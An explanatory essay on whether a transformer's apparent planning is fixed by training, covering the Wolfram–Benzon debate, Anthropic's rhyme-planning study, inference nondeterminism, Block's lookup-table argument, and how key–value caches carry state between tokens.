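# Whether a transformer's planning is fixed by its training

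## What is the argument that a transformer only follows trained pathways?

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they often write as if they knew where a text was going. For example, a model may introduce a dragon that the heroine later tames, or write a line of verse that leads naturally to its rhyme. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether this is planning. Sceptics argue, based on how these models run, that a transformer can only process its input along routes set during training, so an apparent plan is a *trained pathway* that the model follows rather than devises.

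### How a transformer writes

*What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), by the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, explains ChatGPT's machinery to general readers. It describes GPT-3, the network that ran inside ChatGPT at the time, but takes most of its worked examples from GPT-2, an earlier and smaller model. These networks process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words such as "pre" or "ing". They have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and represent each one as a number, such as 914 for "the" in GPT-2.

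The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The resulting lists pass through a stack of layers, which GPT-3 groups into 96 blocks. Each block begins with attention, which mixes information from earlier positions into the list at each position. Attention can carry information from a noun to a verb many words later, for example. An ordinary neural-network layer then transforms the result. Each neuron in this layer multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the total, giving f(w · x + b).

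Much of the later dispute depends on the difference between a network's weights and its activations. The weights are the multipliers, 175 billion of them in GPT-3. During training, developers feed the network passages of text, a few hundred billion words in all, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error in its predictions. A further round of training then favours whole answers that people rate highly. Once training is finished, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the values that the network computes from the text it is processing. They differ from prompt to prompt, and the activations for a given prompt don't exist until somebody supplies it.

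One run through the layers is a forward pass. Values move from lower layers to higher ones and never back, and within a single pass each neuron does its work once. At the top, the network converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If θ stands for all the weights and x₁, …, xₙ for the tokens so far, the whole pass amounts to one large function:

P(next token | x₁, …, xₙ) = F_θ(x₁, …, xₙ)

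A separate and much simpler step picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Wolfram found that this produces flat, repetitive essays. Most chatbots instead pick at random from the distribution, with a setting called temperature that controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. In practice, it also keeps the attention results for earlier tokens in a key–value cache to avoid computing them again. Later tokens can use these results but not change them.

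Wolfram calls the repetition an "outer loop" and points out that each pass through it produces a visible token. Newer models that reason before they answer generate that reasoning as tokens from the same loop. The programmer Armin Ronacher, writing in August 2026, describes the separation between reasoning and answer as a learned convention, since training teaches the model to keep its scratch work out of the final text.

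### Wolfram, Benzon and the five-part story

In a livestream on 17 February 2023, Wolfram said that ChatGPT "doesn't have a global plan about what's going to happen" and only finds the best next word, given what it has already written.

Two days later, Bill Benzon, a writer who had long studied how stories are built, objected in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (Benzon, 2023), which also appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI research. He argued that ChatGPT's stories do follow a loose plan, with five segments he named Donné, Disturb, Plan, Execute and Celebrate. The story introduces its characters and place, something disturbs them, the protagonist thinks and travels, a contest follows, and everyone rejoices. The outline doesn't dictate any particular sentence, but it limits what kind of sentence can come where. Benzon compared it to a jazz solo,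 in which the player doesn't know which notes are coming but knows from the conventions of the tune when the solo must end, and that knowledge affects the notes.

Benzon's evidence came from typing "Tell me a story" into well over a dozen separate sessions. The stories kept following the same structure, almost always with a dragon or some other element of fantasy. One story describes the character, hair and voice of a princess called Aurora for three sentences, then introduces the dragon in the fourth. That change of subject needs an explanation, and Benzon thought that "predicting the next word" did not provide one.

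Some commenters on Benzon's LessWrong post said that the five-part shape comes from the training text. People who write simple stories use it constantly, so a network trained on their stories will reproduce it. Such a pattern is a *stored regularity*, meaning that the model has retained what tends to follow what and can apply it without representing the ending. One commenter suggested that a simple rule might be enough: if nothing is on the page, this must be the beginning, and if the page holds a beginning, this must be the middle. A writer who attends only to their current place in the story will produce stories with a beginning, a middle and an end, and may not know how a story will end until it does.

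Another commenter proposed a test in which a person writes the first half of a typical ChatGPT story and asks the model to complete it. The second half will presumably have the usual structure, although the model had no part in planning the first. Benzon answered that the model had at least read the first half and could complete it according to a plan of its own. The exchange doesn't settle the question, because both sides predict the same completion.

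Some of ChatGPT's output looked closer to plain recall. Three of Benzon's sessions had produced versions of "Jack and the Beanstalk", and the blog Language Log published another, titled *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, with the cow, the old man and the magic beans, though nothing in the prompt called for Jack. Benzon attributed this to an accident of history that strongly influenced the model.

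The other reply, made by several commenters, was that a transformer can store a plan only in the text. A human storyteller can also carry a plan from one sentence to the next in thoughts that never reach the page. On this view, whatever plan a transformer forms at "Once upon a" it must form again from nothing at "Once upon a time", and the new plan may be quite different. One commenter wrote that the model "has nowhere to put the plan except for plain sight". The same person compared the model to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which plays just as well from a position it is given as from one it reached by its own moves, since any plan it has is on the board. Another commenter offered a thought experiment in which a user tells ChatGPT to think of a number and keep it secret.

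A different reply used a theorem of elementary probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of those before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

So drawing tokens one at a time from the right conditional probabilities is equivalent to drawing a complete text from the distribution of complete texts. The commenter thought this almost fully explained why the output of language models seems to take the whole text into account. It does explain how word-by-word output can be coherent, which weakens Benzon's evidence of recurring shape. But the theorem applies whether or not a model plans. The correct probability of an opening word is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it, and the theorem doesn't show how a network estimates that sum well.

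Benzon changed position within days. In an update of 21 February, Benzon accepted that ChatGPT works purely by next-token prediction, but now held that the plan is "smeared" over the weights. On this account, the model must go through all the weights before it can produce a token, and each cycle of prediction in effect reassembles the plan. Elsewhere in the thread, Benzon added that the people who wrote the training stories had plans, and that the structure of those plans survives in the weights. One commenter had already offered a compatible explanation. When the network runs on "Once upon a time", it computes the same values for the first three words as it did on the previous run, and then a new set for "time". On this view, each run reproduces the previous plan and adds a little to it.

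This position is close to that of the sceptics, who also say that the structure of the stories came from human authors by way of the weights. Benzon originally pictured a story as a valley in a landscape, entered at one end and left at the other, and that image could also describe a trained pathway. One participant remarked that everyone seemed to agree on what the network computes and to differ only on what to call it. This is mostly right, but "the plan is in the weights" can mean either that the weights hold the outline of the story, ready for use, or that they hold the means of working out an outline from a prompt.

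### The same objection in 2025

Two years later, an experiment challenged this argument. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported finding candidate rhyme words active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model began the line that would end in one of them. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation. Programmers on the site Hacker News debated the company's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), and made many of the same points as commenters in the LessWrong thread. A commenter posting as astrange accepted "think" as a metaphor but objected to "planning ahead", arguing that the model has nowhere to put a plan and no memory after it outputs a token. If this counted as planning, astrange wrote, a computer program would also be planning ahead whenever it was at the start of a function with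 more of the function left to execute.

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, gave a smaller example. When asked what to call a person who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" rather than "A", the model needs some information about the next word. Olah called this planning on a very small scale.

The replies to Olah are among the clearest statements of the sceptical view. The commenter bobsomers asked why choosing "an" before "astronomer" was anything more than a learned statistical artifact. If English made an exception and used "a" there, bobsomers argued, the model would have learned that too, simply because descriptions of astronomers would contain "a" more often. Another commenter, lsy, agreed that activations connected with "astronomer" make "an" more likely, but didn't think this involved going ahead to the later word and coming back,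 because the question about the stars had already indirectly settled the choice. A third, cgdl, took planning to mean some form of search, ideally with backtracking, and said that the architecture rules this out while the model is running.

Olah agreed with Bobsomers that the model had learned the behaviour from its training text, but disagreed about what kind of mechanism it had learned. Olah argued that a network could in principle memorise many separate situations that call for "an", but that at some point a circuit that anticipates the coming word becomes simpler to learn than tens of thousands of unrelated cases. Olah also said that a trace of the model's internal steps, which Anthropic had not published, showed a feature for "astronomer" driving the choice of "an". Another participant asked the sceptics what made them think that planning in humans is more than a learned statistical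 artifact.

### The argument step by step

Few of these commenters gave the whole argument. Tiago Chamba, also on LessWrong, came close by arguing that the network only feeds forward, that a token can't be changed once the model outputs it, and that the intermediate states, the model's "working memory", are completely wiped before the next run. Chamba concluded that the architecture is poorly suited to deep thinking, but allowed that models might learn to cope by keeping their working memory in the text they write. The sceptics of planning go further. Their argument, assembled from various sources, has four premises and a conclusion.

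1. Frozen weights. Nothing that happens while the model writes alters its weights, so it has no abilities that it lacked when training ended.
2. Same tokens, same successors. A given sequence of tokens always leads to the same probabilities for the next one. Under greedy decoding it therefore always leads to the same continuation. Where the program draws tokens at random, chance varies the text, but the weights still dictate the odds.
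3. No search. The model does not generate several continuations, evaluate them and choose by the result. It commits to one token and moves on.
4. No rearranged working memory. The model carries no private notes from one token to the next that it could revise as the text develops.

The conclusion is that what looks like a plan is a trained pathway. On this view, the route from the prompt to the ending already existed when training finished, and the model only follows it.

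All four premises are about how a transformer runs, not about planning. To reach the conclusion, a sceptic must add that planning requires something the premises rule out, and sceptics disagree about what that is. According to cgdl, planning requires search. According to astrange and many on LessWrong, it requires a place to keep the plan and a memory that outlasts the token. Those who explained Benzon's stories as a habit of the training text were more concerned with whose plan it was. They held that the plan belonged to the human authors and that the model had inherited its outward form. These are separate objections, and answering one may not answer the others. For example, showing that activations can store information about a later word would matter a good deal to astrange but very little to cgdl.

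### Three meanings of "fixed by training"

The conclusion also depends on training having fixed the model's behaviour in advance, which can mean at least three different things.

The weakest claim is that training has fixed the *function*, meaning that the weights and architecture determine the output probabilities for every possible input. The premises about frozen weights and identical successors amount to this claim.

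The much stronger claim that training has stored each particular output, so that the model only retrieves its sentences, cannot be true in general. ChatGPT's frequent use of Jack and the beanstalk suggests that something like this happens occasionally, but there are far too many possible sentences to store. Wolfram calculates that 40,000 common English words make 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion possible triples, and that the possible 20-word passages outnumber the particles in the universe. These could not all fit into 175 billion weights. Wolfram also thinks that the network does not store the training text itself, and that the weights are some kind of distributed encoding of the text's overall structure.

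The remaining claim, about the *content of the plan*, is that whatever outline or goal guides a piece of writing already existed in that form before anyone typed the prompt. This can be true even when the claim about stored outputs is false. For example, Benzon's five segments might be a ready-made template that the model fills with a princess and a dragon that no earlier story had combined in quite that way. Sceptics who say that the model only follows a pathway usually need this claim. It is also one natural reading of Benzon's statement that the plan is smeared over the weights.

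Neither of the stronger claims follows from the function being fixed, as a simple route-finding program shows. The program reads a list of roads with their travel times, adds up the time for each possible route and prints the quickest, one town at a time. On an invented map of four towns, it takes 3 minutes to get from Ash to Birch and 2 from Ash to Cedar. It then takes 4 minutes to get from Birch to Dale and 6 from Cedar to Dale. To find the quickest route from Ash to Dale, the program compares 3 + 4 = 7 with 2 + 6 = 8 and prints "Birch", then "Dale". Cedar is nearer to Ash, but the program prints "Birch" because the road from there to Dale is quicker. If that road slows to 9 minutes, the totals become 12 and 8, and the program prints "Cedar" first.

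Nobody changed the program's code between the two runs, and the same map always produces the same route, so the program's function is fixed. But the code contains no stored list of routes, and the plan to go through Birch did not exist beforehand, because the towns did not. The program formed the plan when it added up the times. The route was implicit in the code and the map together, much as the product of two large numbers is implicit in the rules of multiplication, but this only means that the function is fixed.

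Unlike a transformer, the route-finding program searches and keeps running totals in a working memory, so a sceptic who relies on those differences can reject the comparison. But the program plans even though it is as fixed as ChatGPT with its frozen weights, and its output is as repeatable. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on the premises about search and memory.

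## Does giving the same output for the same input rule out planning?

The premise that the same tokens always lead to the same successors runs two steps together. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, separate them. The network first computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. Nothing random happens in this step, so the weights and the text settle the scores, apart from small numerical effects. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

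pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the tutorial's example, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, each naming an action. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding picks the lookup every time. A sampling program instead draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup and one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects escalation, so a draw of 0.70 escalates the case. The lookup's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2, but the scores stay the same.

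The randomness in sampling comes from outside the network, normally from a pseudo-random number generator. This is an algorithm that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so sampled text is also repeatable if someone fixes the seed and everything else.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Commercial services still give different answers to the same prompt when the temperature is set to zero, which should remove chance. Programs treat this setting as a request for greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the answers still vary.

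Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine keeps three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 leaves 0.1. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

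The lab found that the variation comes from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The routines for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a prompt can go through slightly different arithmetic at a busy moment than at a quiet one. The server would give exactly the same outputs if it received exactly the same requests from everyone, but a single user can't control what others send. Many programmers had blamed the graphics chips that run language models, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab found this explanation mostly wrong, because such a chip gives exactly the same result each time it multiplies the same two matrices, and a typical forward pass contains no operation that depends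 on which calculation finishes first.

To measure the effect, the lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a rounding error usually doesn't change which token ranks first, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. The rest of the text then builds on a different word.

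The lab then rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% after LMSYS built the method into SGLang, a program for serving models. Some tests had produced as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials, but each produced only one in the deterministic mode. Users can also fix a seed for each request, which makes sampling above temperature zero repeatable too.

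Like batch size, the type and number of chips and the number format change what models write under greedy decoding, according to evidence cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that if those sub-networks have limited capacity, which ones a token reaches can depend on what other people's requests contain.

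As a mathematical function, the network therefore always gives the same output for the same input, but a deployed service does so only if its operators take steps to ensure it. The variation in a service's output is not evidence that models plan, because neither pseudo-random sampling nor server load depends on where a story is going. If a model had no plan under greedy decoding, choosing its words at random would not give it one. Nor did the Qwen model plan any less when engineers changed the order of some additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic inference and, in its subtitle, calls variability the heartbeat of artificial cognition. Sampling many answers can reveal possibilities that a single greedy answer hides, but the weights and the prompt already determine how likely each of them is.

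### A perfect player and its table

The route-finding program has already shown that a fixed, repeatable program can plan. Noughts and crosses makes it possible to compare a planner with a table that makes exactly the same moves. Suppose that a program plays O against a person playing X, and that the squares are numbered from 1 to 9. After three moves the board looks like this, with O to play:

```
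X | 2 | 3
4 | O | 6
7 | 8 | X
```

The program uses minimax, a method that examines every way the game could continue. It scores a finished game +1 if O has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if X has won. It then works backwards, giving each unfinished position s a value V(s):

V(s) = the highest value O can reach in one move, if it is O's turn

V(s) = the lowest value X can reach in one move, if it is X's turn

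Taking the corner at 3 loses for O. It threatens to complete the diagonal 3–5–7, but X must then block at 7, which gives X two threats at once, at 4 and at 8. O can stop only one of them, so the move is worth −1. The corner at 7 loses in the same way. Taking square 2 threatens to complete the middle column, so X must block at 8. O then blocks at 7, X at 3, O at 6 and X at 4, and the game is drawn. The other side squares also lead to draws. Every time the program is given this board, it therefore finds four moves worth 0 and plays the one with the lowest number, which is 2.

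Suppose someone runs the program on all 4,520 positions in which a player still has to move, assuming X always starts, and records each answer in a table. A second program looks up the current board in the table and plays the move listed there. The two programs make the same moves in every game, but the first rejects a corner because it has computed how X would respond to a move there, while the second reads the number 2 from the table.

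The first program plans by any ordinary standard, since it chooses a move by working out what would follow from it. The table records the results of earlier planning. Both are deterministic, so determinism can't be what separates them. An observer can tell them apart only by looking at the inner process or by changing the rules, for example so that three in a row loses. A sceptic who calls a transformer's apparent plan a trained pathway is in effect saying that the transformer resembles the table. That may be right, but giving the same output for the same input is no evidence for it, because both programs do that.

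### Determinism and deliberation

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether people really decide anything if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Daniel Dennett, who thought that determinism and free choice are compatible, used chess programs to argue that they do. He imagined two programs playing a long series of games on one computer, with a pseudo-random number generator providing variety. If the computer were restarted from the same state, the whole series would repeat move for move. Yet the best explanation of why one program usually wins would still refer to the moves it considers and how well it evaluates them. Dennett thought it can even make sense to say that the losing program could have castled, if this means that it would have castled in slightly different circumstances.

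Incompatibilists, who hold that determinism rules out free will, reject that reading of "could have". Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) argues that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. Van Inwagen also held that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing it is possible to do it.

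Even if van Inwagen is right, his conclusion is about freedom rather than planning. A deterministic chess player that had beliefs might be mistaken in thinking that several moves were open to it, but it would still have compared them and chosen one because of the comparison. If planning required options that are open in van Inwagen's sense, no chess program could plan, and neither could humans if their brains are deterministic, so the objection is not specific to transformers.

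### Block's machine

If a table can match a planner at noughts and crosses, perhaps a bigger one could match a person in conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used such a table to argue against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity for sensible conversation. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

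Block imagined a very large team listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour and keeping those in which one party's replies are always sensible. The team might base these replies on a particular character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. A machine stores the conversations the team keeps. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

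The machine could set up a joke in its second reply and deliver the punchline in its tenth. Block nevertheless concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it in advance and put it on the list. Because the machine chooses at random, it can answer the same question differently on different days, but this doesn't make it more intelligent. Block's general conclusion, called *psychologism*, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Whether behaviour is planned also depends on the processing that produces it.

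Block did not think that the intelligence of every designed machine belongs to its designers. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, Block wrote, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. A sceptic who likens a language model to Block's machine, with human authors in place of the programmers, must therefore show that training left the model with something like the machine's list, not just that the model owes everything to its training.

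Some critics deny that the list would be unintelligent. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Only finitely many things can happen to the program in an hour, so a compiler, which is software that translates and streamlines programs, could expand its main loop mechanically, step by step, into an enormous nest of "if" statements equivalent to Block's table. The program's behaviour would never change, and McDermott sees no step at which its intelligence would disappear. The table might then be an intelligent program in an unusual form.

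This argument is less persuasive for planning. If a compiler turned the minimax program into a table, it would compare the continuations while it was running, and nothing would compare them during the game. It may be impossible to name the step that removed the planning, but gradual changes can still add up to a real difference, as when someone goes bald one hair at a time.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This objection has little force for a short enough game such as noughts and crosses, where the table makes every move that the minimax program makes. As long as the rules stay the same, the two differ only in their processes.

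### How much a model could look up

Block needed the conversation machine to be logically possible, not practical. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences. Even if only 10¹⁵ of them made sense, a conversation of 100 sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. In McDermott's larger count, a judge limited to 500 characters of mostly common words could type about 10³⁶⁷ different messages at each turn, and 50 exchanges would need a tree with more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ branching points.

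These numbers don't undermine a conceptual argument, but they matter for real machines. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) calculated how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation if it used the whole universe for storage. Shieber estimated the universe's capacity at about 10¹²⁰ bits, then raised this to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous. The number of possible conversations grows so fast with their length that even this store would cover only about 670 characters, or 140 words, less than a minute of speech. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also allowed for the time a signal needs to cross such a large device, and reduced the limit to about 27 seconds.

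A language model has far less room, and Wolfram's count of word sequences already rules out storing them all. Counting in tokens, Hydari and Iqbal get 50,000²⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³. Nearly all of these are gibberish that no one will ever type, so a fairer count includes only plausible English. Shieber assumes that each English word carries about five bits of information, so each extra word multiplies the number of likely passages by 2⁵, or 32. For 20 words this gives 32²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is close to Miller's figure.

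GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 2.8 trillion bits if each is stored in 16 bits, a common format. There are about 1.1 trillion likely passages of eight words and 35 trillion of nine, so a table of that size couldn't cover all the nine-word passages, even with only one bit for each. Newer models are often larger, but ten times the storage would add less than one word to the passage length the table could cover. When a model gives a sensible reply to a new 20-word question, it must therefore be computing the reply from something more compact than a list of questions.

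A sceptic can still object that a compact rule can be shallow. A table that records only how often each token follows each other token is one example. With 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries, which would fit easily into GPT-3's weights. It can propose a next token for any of the 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts, nearly all of which it has never stored, but it uses only the last token and has no information about an ending. Block describes another example, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It worked mainly by spotting keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program could respond to any sentence, and it fooled some people for a while.

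The counting argument therefore rules out a complete list of replies, but not stored patterns. In the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner consider whether language models might be *approximate* lookup tables that reproduce common patterns from their training text. They conclude, with some qualifications, that models do more than this, based on experiments and studies of the models' internal mechanisms rather than on counting. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Cameron Yetman likewise argues that internal representations drive at least some of what models do. Yetman's test is whether an internal state carries information about something and helps produce behaviour that depends on that information, which a count of possible texts could not establish.

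One network can even switch from memorising answers to working them out. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network first memorised the examples, then learned a general method, and afterwards the memorised part disappeared. It could answer its training questions correctly both before and after the change, so asking them again would not have revealed which method it was using.

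## Where could a plan be kept between one word and the next?

When a transformer processes a token, it can use the results it computed for earlier tokens. Chamba and astrange were therefore both mistaken in arguing that the network keeps no memory from one token to the next. This also counts against the premise that a transformer has nowhere to keep a plan while it writes. But the model can't edit the earlier results or use them to store a secret choice that the text doesn't determine.

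### What the key–value cache holds

In each layer, attention computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values, so an earlier token whose key closely matches the query has a large influence. Processing later tokens requires the earlier keys and values but not the earlier queries, so the cache stores only the keys and values for each token in each layer. As *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains, the network then computes keys and values only for the new token.

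For each token, GPT-3's keys and values contain 2 × 96 × 12,288, or about 2.4 million, numbers. The network computes them from its activations, so they can encode inferences about the text as well as the words themselves.

Adding a token leaves all of these numbers unchanged because of the causal mask, a rule that lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suppose that the text is "Once upon a" and the model adds "time". In the first layer, the activations at "upon" depend only on "Once" and "upon", so they stay the same. In the second layer, they depend on the first-layer activations at those two words, which haven't changed either, and the same reasoning applies all the way up. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this as an equation. If h(i, l) is the list of numbers at position i in layer l, s is the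 text so far and w is a new token, then:

h(i, l) for s followed by w = h(i, l) for s alone

A program without a cache would process the whole text again at every step. It would compute the same keys and values that a cache would have supplied, apart from rounding differences, so the cache saves time without affecting what the model writes.

Even without a cache, the model can't reach a different result for the earlier words when it repeats the work. If a representation of a later event forms at "a", it is also available at "time" and at every word after that. This answers the objection on LessWrong that each new word might bring a quite different plan. Researchers call it pre-caching when a model computes something at one token that only later tokens will need.

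### How far a transformer resembles a recurrent network

One commenter on Benzon's post made a similar point by citing a paper about recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. These networks, which transformers largely replaced, carry a set of numbers called a hidden state from each token to the next and update it as they read. In *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues showed that a transformer with a simplified form of attention does the same. They started from a general formula for the output y at position i, where q, k and v are queries, keys and values and "sim" measures how well a query matches a key:

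yᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ), for all j up to i

In the simplified form, called linear attention, sim(q, k) is the product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ turns each list into a list of positive features. The query can then be taken outside the sums, which leaves two running totals:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ) vᵢᵀ

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ Sᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀ zᵢ

For example, suppose each list is a single number. Two tokens have key features of 2 and 3 and values of 10 and 20, and the second token's query feature is 4. Attention scores the tokens at 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 3 = 12, so the output is (8 × 10 + 12 × 20) / (8 + 12) = 16. The totals are S = 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 80 and z = 2 + 3 = 5, and they give the same output, since 4 × 80 / (4 × 5) = 16. A third token would simply add to these totals, so the program can discard the first two tokens and keep only S and z, which are the hidden state of an RNN.

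The equivalence is less exact for the transformers behind most chatbots, which measure similarity with an exponential. As Katharopoulos and colleagues note, writing the exponential as a product of features would take infinitely many features, so no finite pair of totals can replace ordinary attention exactly. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, 2024) therefore treat the whole list of keys and values as the state. As in an RNN, each step takes the old state and a new token and produces an output and a new state, but here the state gains an entry with every token. They add that the argument also applies to programs that recompute the keys and values instead of caching them.

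An ordinary transformer does carry a state forward, so the claim that only the text survives is false. But it can only add to that state, whereas a typical RNN can rewrite its whole state at every step. Some newer designs fall between the two. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes the total S as a cache compressed into a fixed size, which limits how much it can hold. Designers have therefore added decay, which weakens old contents, and the delta rule, which can replace what the network stored under a similar key.

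### What the model can't revise

An ordinary transformer can't edit its earlier keys and values, but it can still change its plan. If a story takes an unexpected turn, the new tokens add their own keys and values, and later tokens can attend to these more than to the old ones.

The order of the layers is a more serious limit. At a new token, layer 10 can read what layer 9 produced at earlier tokens, but not what layer 50 produced. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, point out that each time a network updates a stored value, the result moves up a layer, until no layers remain. They trained small models on invented programs of 100 statements that set, changed, tested and printed three variables. A transformer with four layers got 33.7% right, and one with eight layers got only 47.4%. A modified version, in which every layer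 could read a blend of all the layers' earlier results, got 99.1%.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its network feeds its final output back in at the next token. It was tested on tracking five items through a series of swaps eight times as long as those in training. It reached 97% accuracy, compared with under 1% for a standard transformer with the same number of layers.

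The limit also appears in ordinary conversation. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a 2025 exchange in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that Fred had taken the day off, picked up a fishing pole and driven to the bank. It gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very probably find a cash machine there. Experiments on a smaller model suggest a cause. That model identified "bank" as a river bank only in its deeper layers, so the shallower layers at later words still had access only to the ambiguous "bank". Mozer and colleagues say that newer models make this error much less often. They also cite a proof that, for some tracking tasks, the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the text's length, although this doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution.

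A plan that forms in a late layer can therefore guide only the layers above it while the model writes the next few words. It can reach the lowest layers again only by affecting the text, which is one reason written reasoning helps. This limit is a handicap for a plan that needs revising at every step, but it matters less for one that stays the same until the model carries it out, such as a word on which to end a line.

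The last restriction, on privacy, is that the weights and the text determine everything in the cache. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains that when a program samples, chance enters only through the token it picks. If the model "decides" on a number without writing it down, no trace of that decision remains in the hardware. The paper concludes that the cache contains no information beyond the tokens. This is technically correct, but a stored result can still be useful because the model doesn't have to compute it again for later tokens.

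A transformer therefore can't make a private choice that the text leaves open. Feeding results from later layers back to earlier ones wouldn't help, because the network would still compute those results from the text. To make such a choice, it would need to draw at random and store the result where the user can't see it.

### Thinking of a number

A commenter on LessWrong proposed a thought experiment in which a user tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, keep it secret and reply only "Ready", then asks yes/no questions about it. The commenter predicted that ChatGPT would not choose a number when it wrote "Ready", and that different questions could lead to different numbers.

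A smaller version shows how this could happen. Suppose that the range is 1 to 10 and that, under greedy decoding, a model happens to follow a simple rule. It answers yes if at least one number would then fit all its answers so far, and otherwise it answers no. Three questions in different orders give these results:

| Questions, in order | Answers | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Is it even? Is it prime? Is it over 5? | yes, yes, no | 2 |
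| Is it over 5? Is it prime? Is it even? | yes, yes, no | 7 |
| Is it over 5? Is it even? Is it prime? | yes, yes, no | 6, 8 or 10 |

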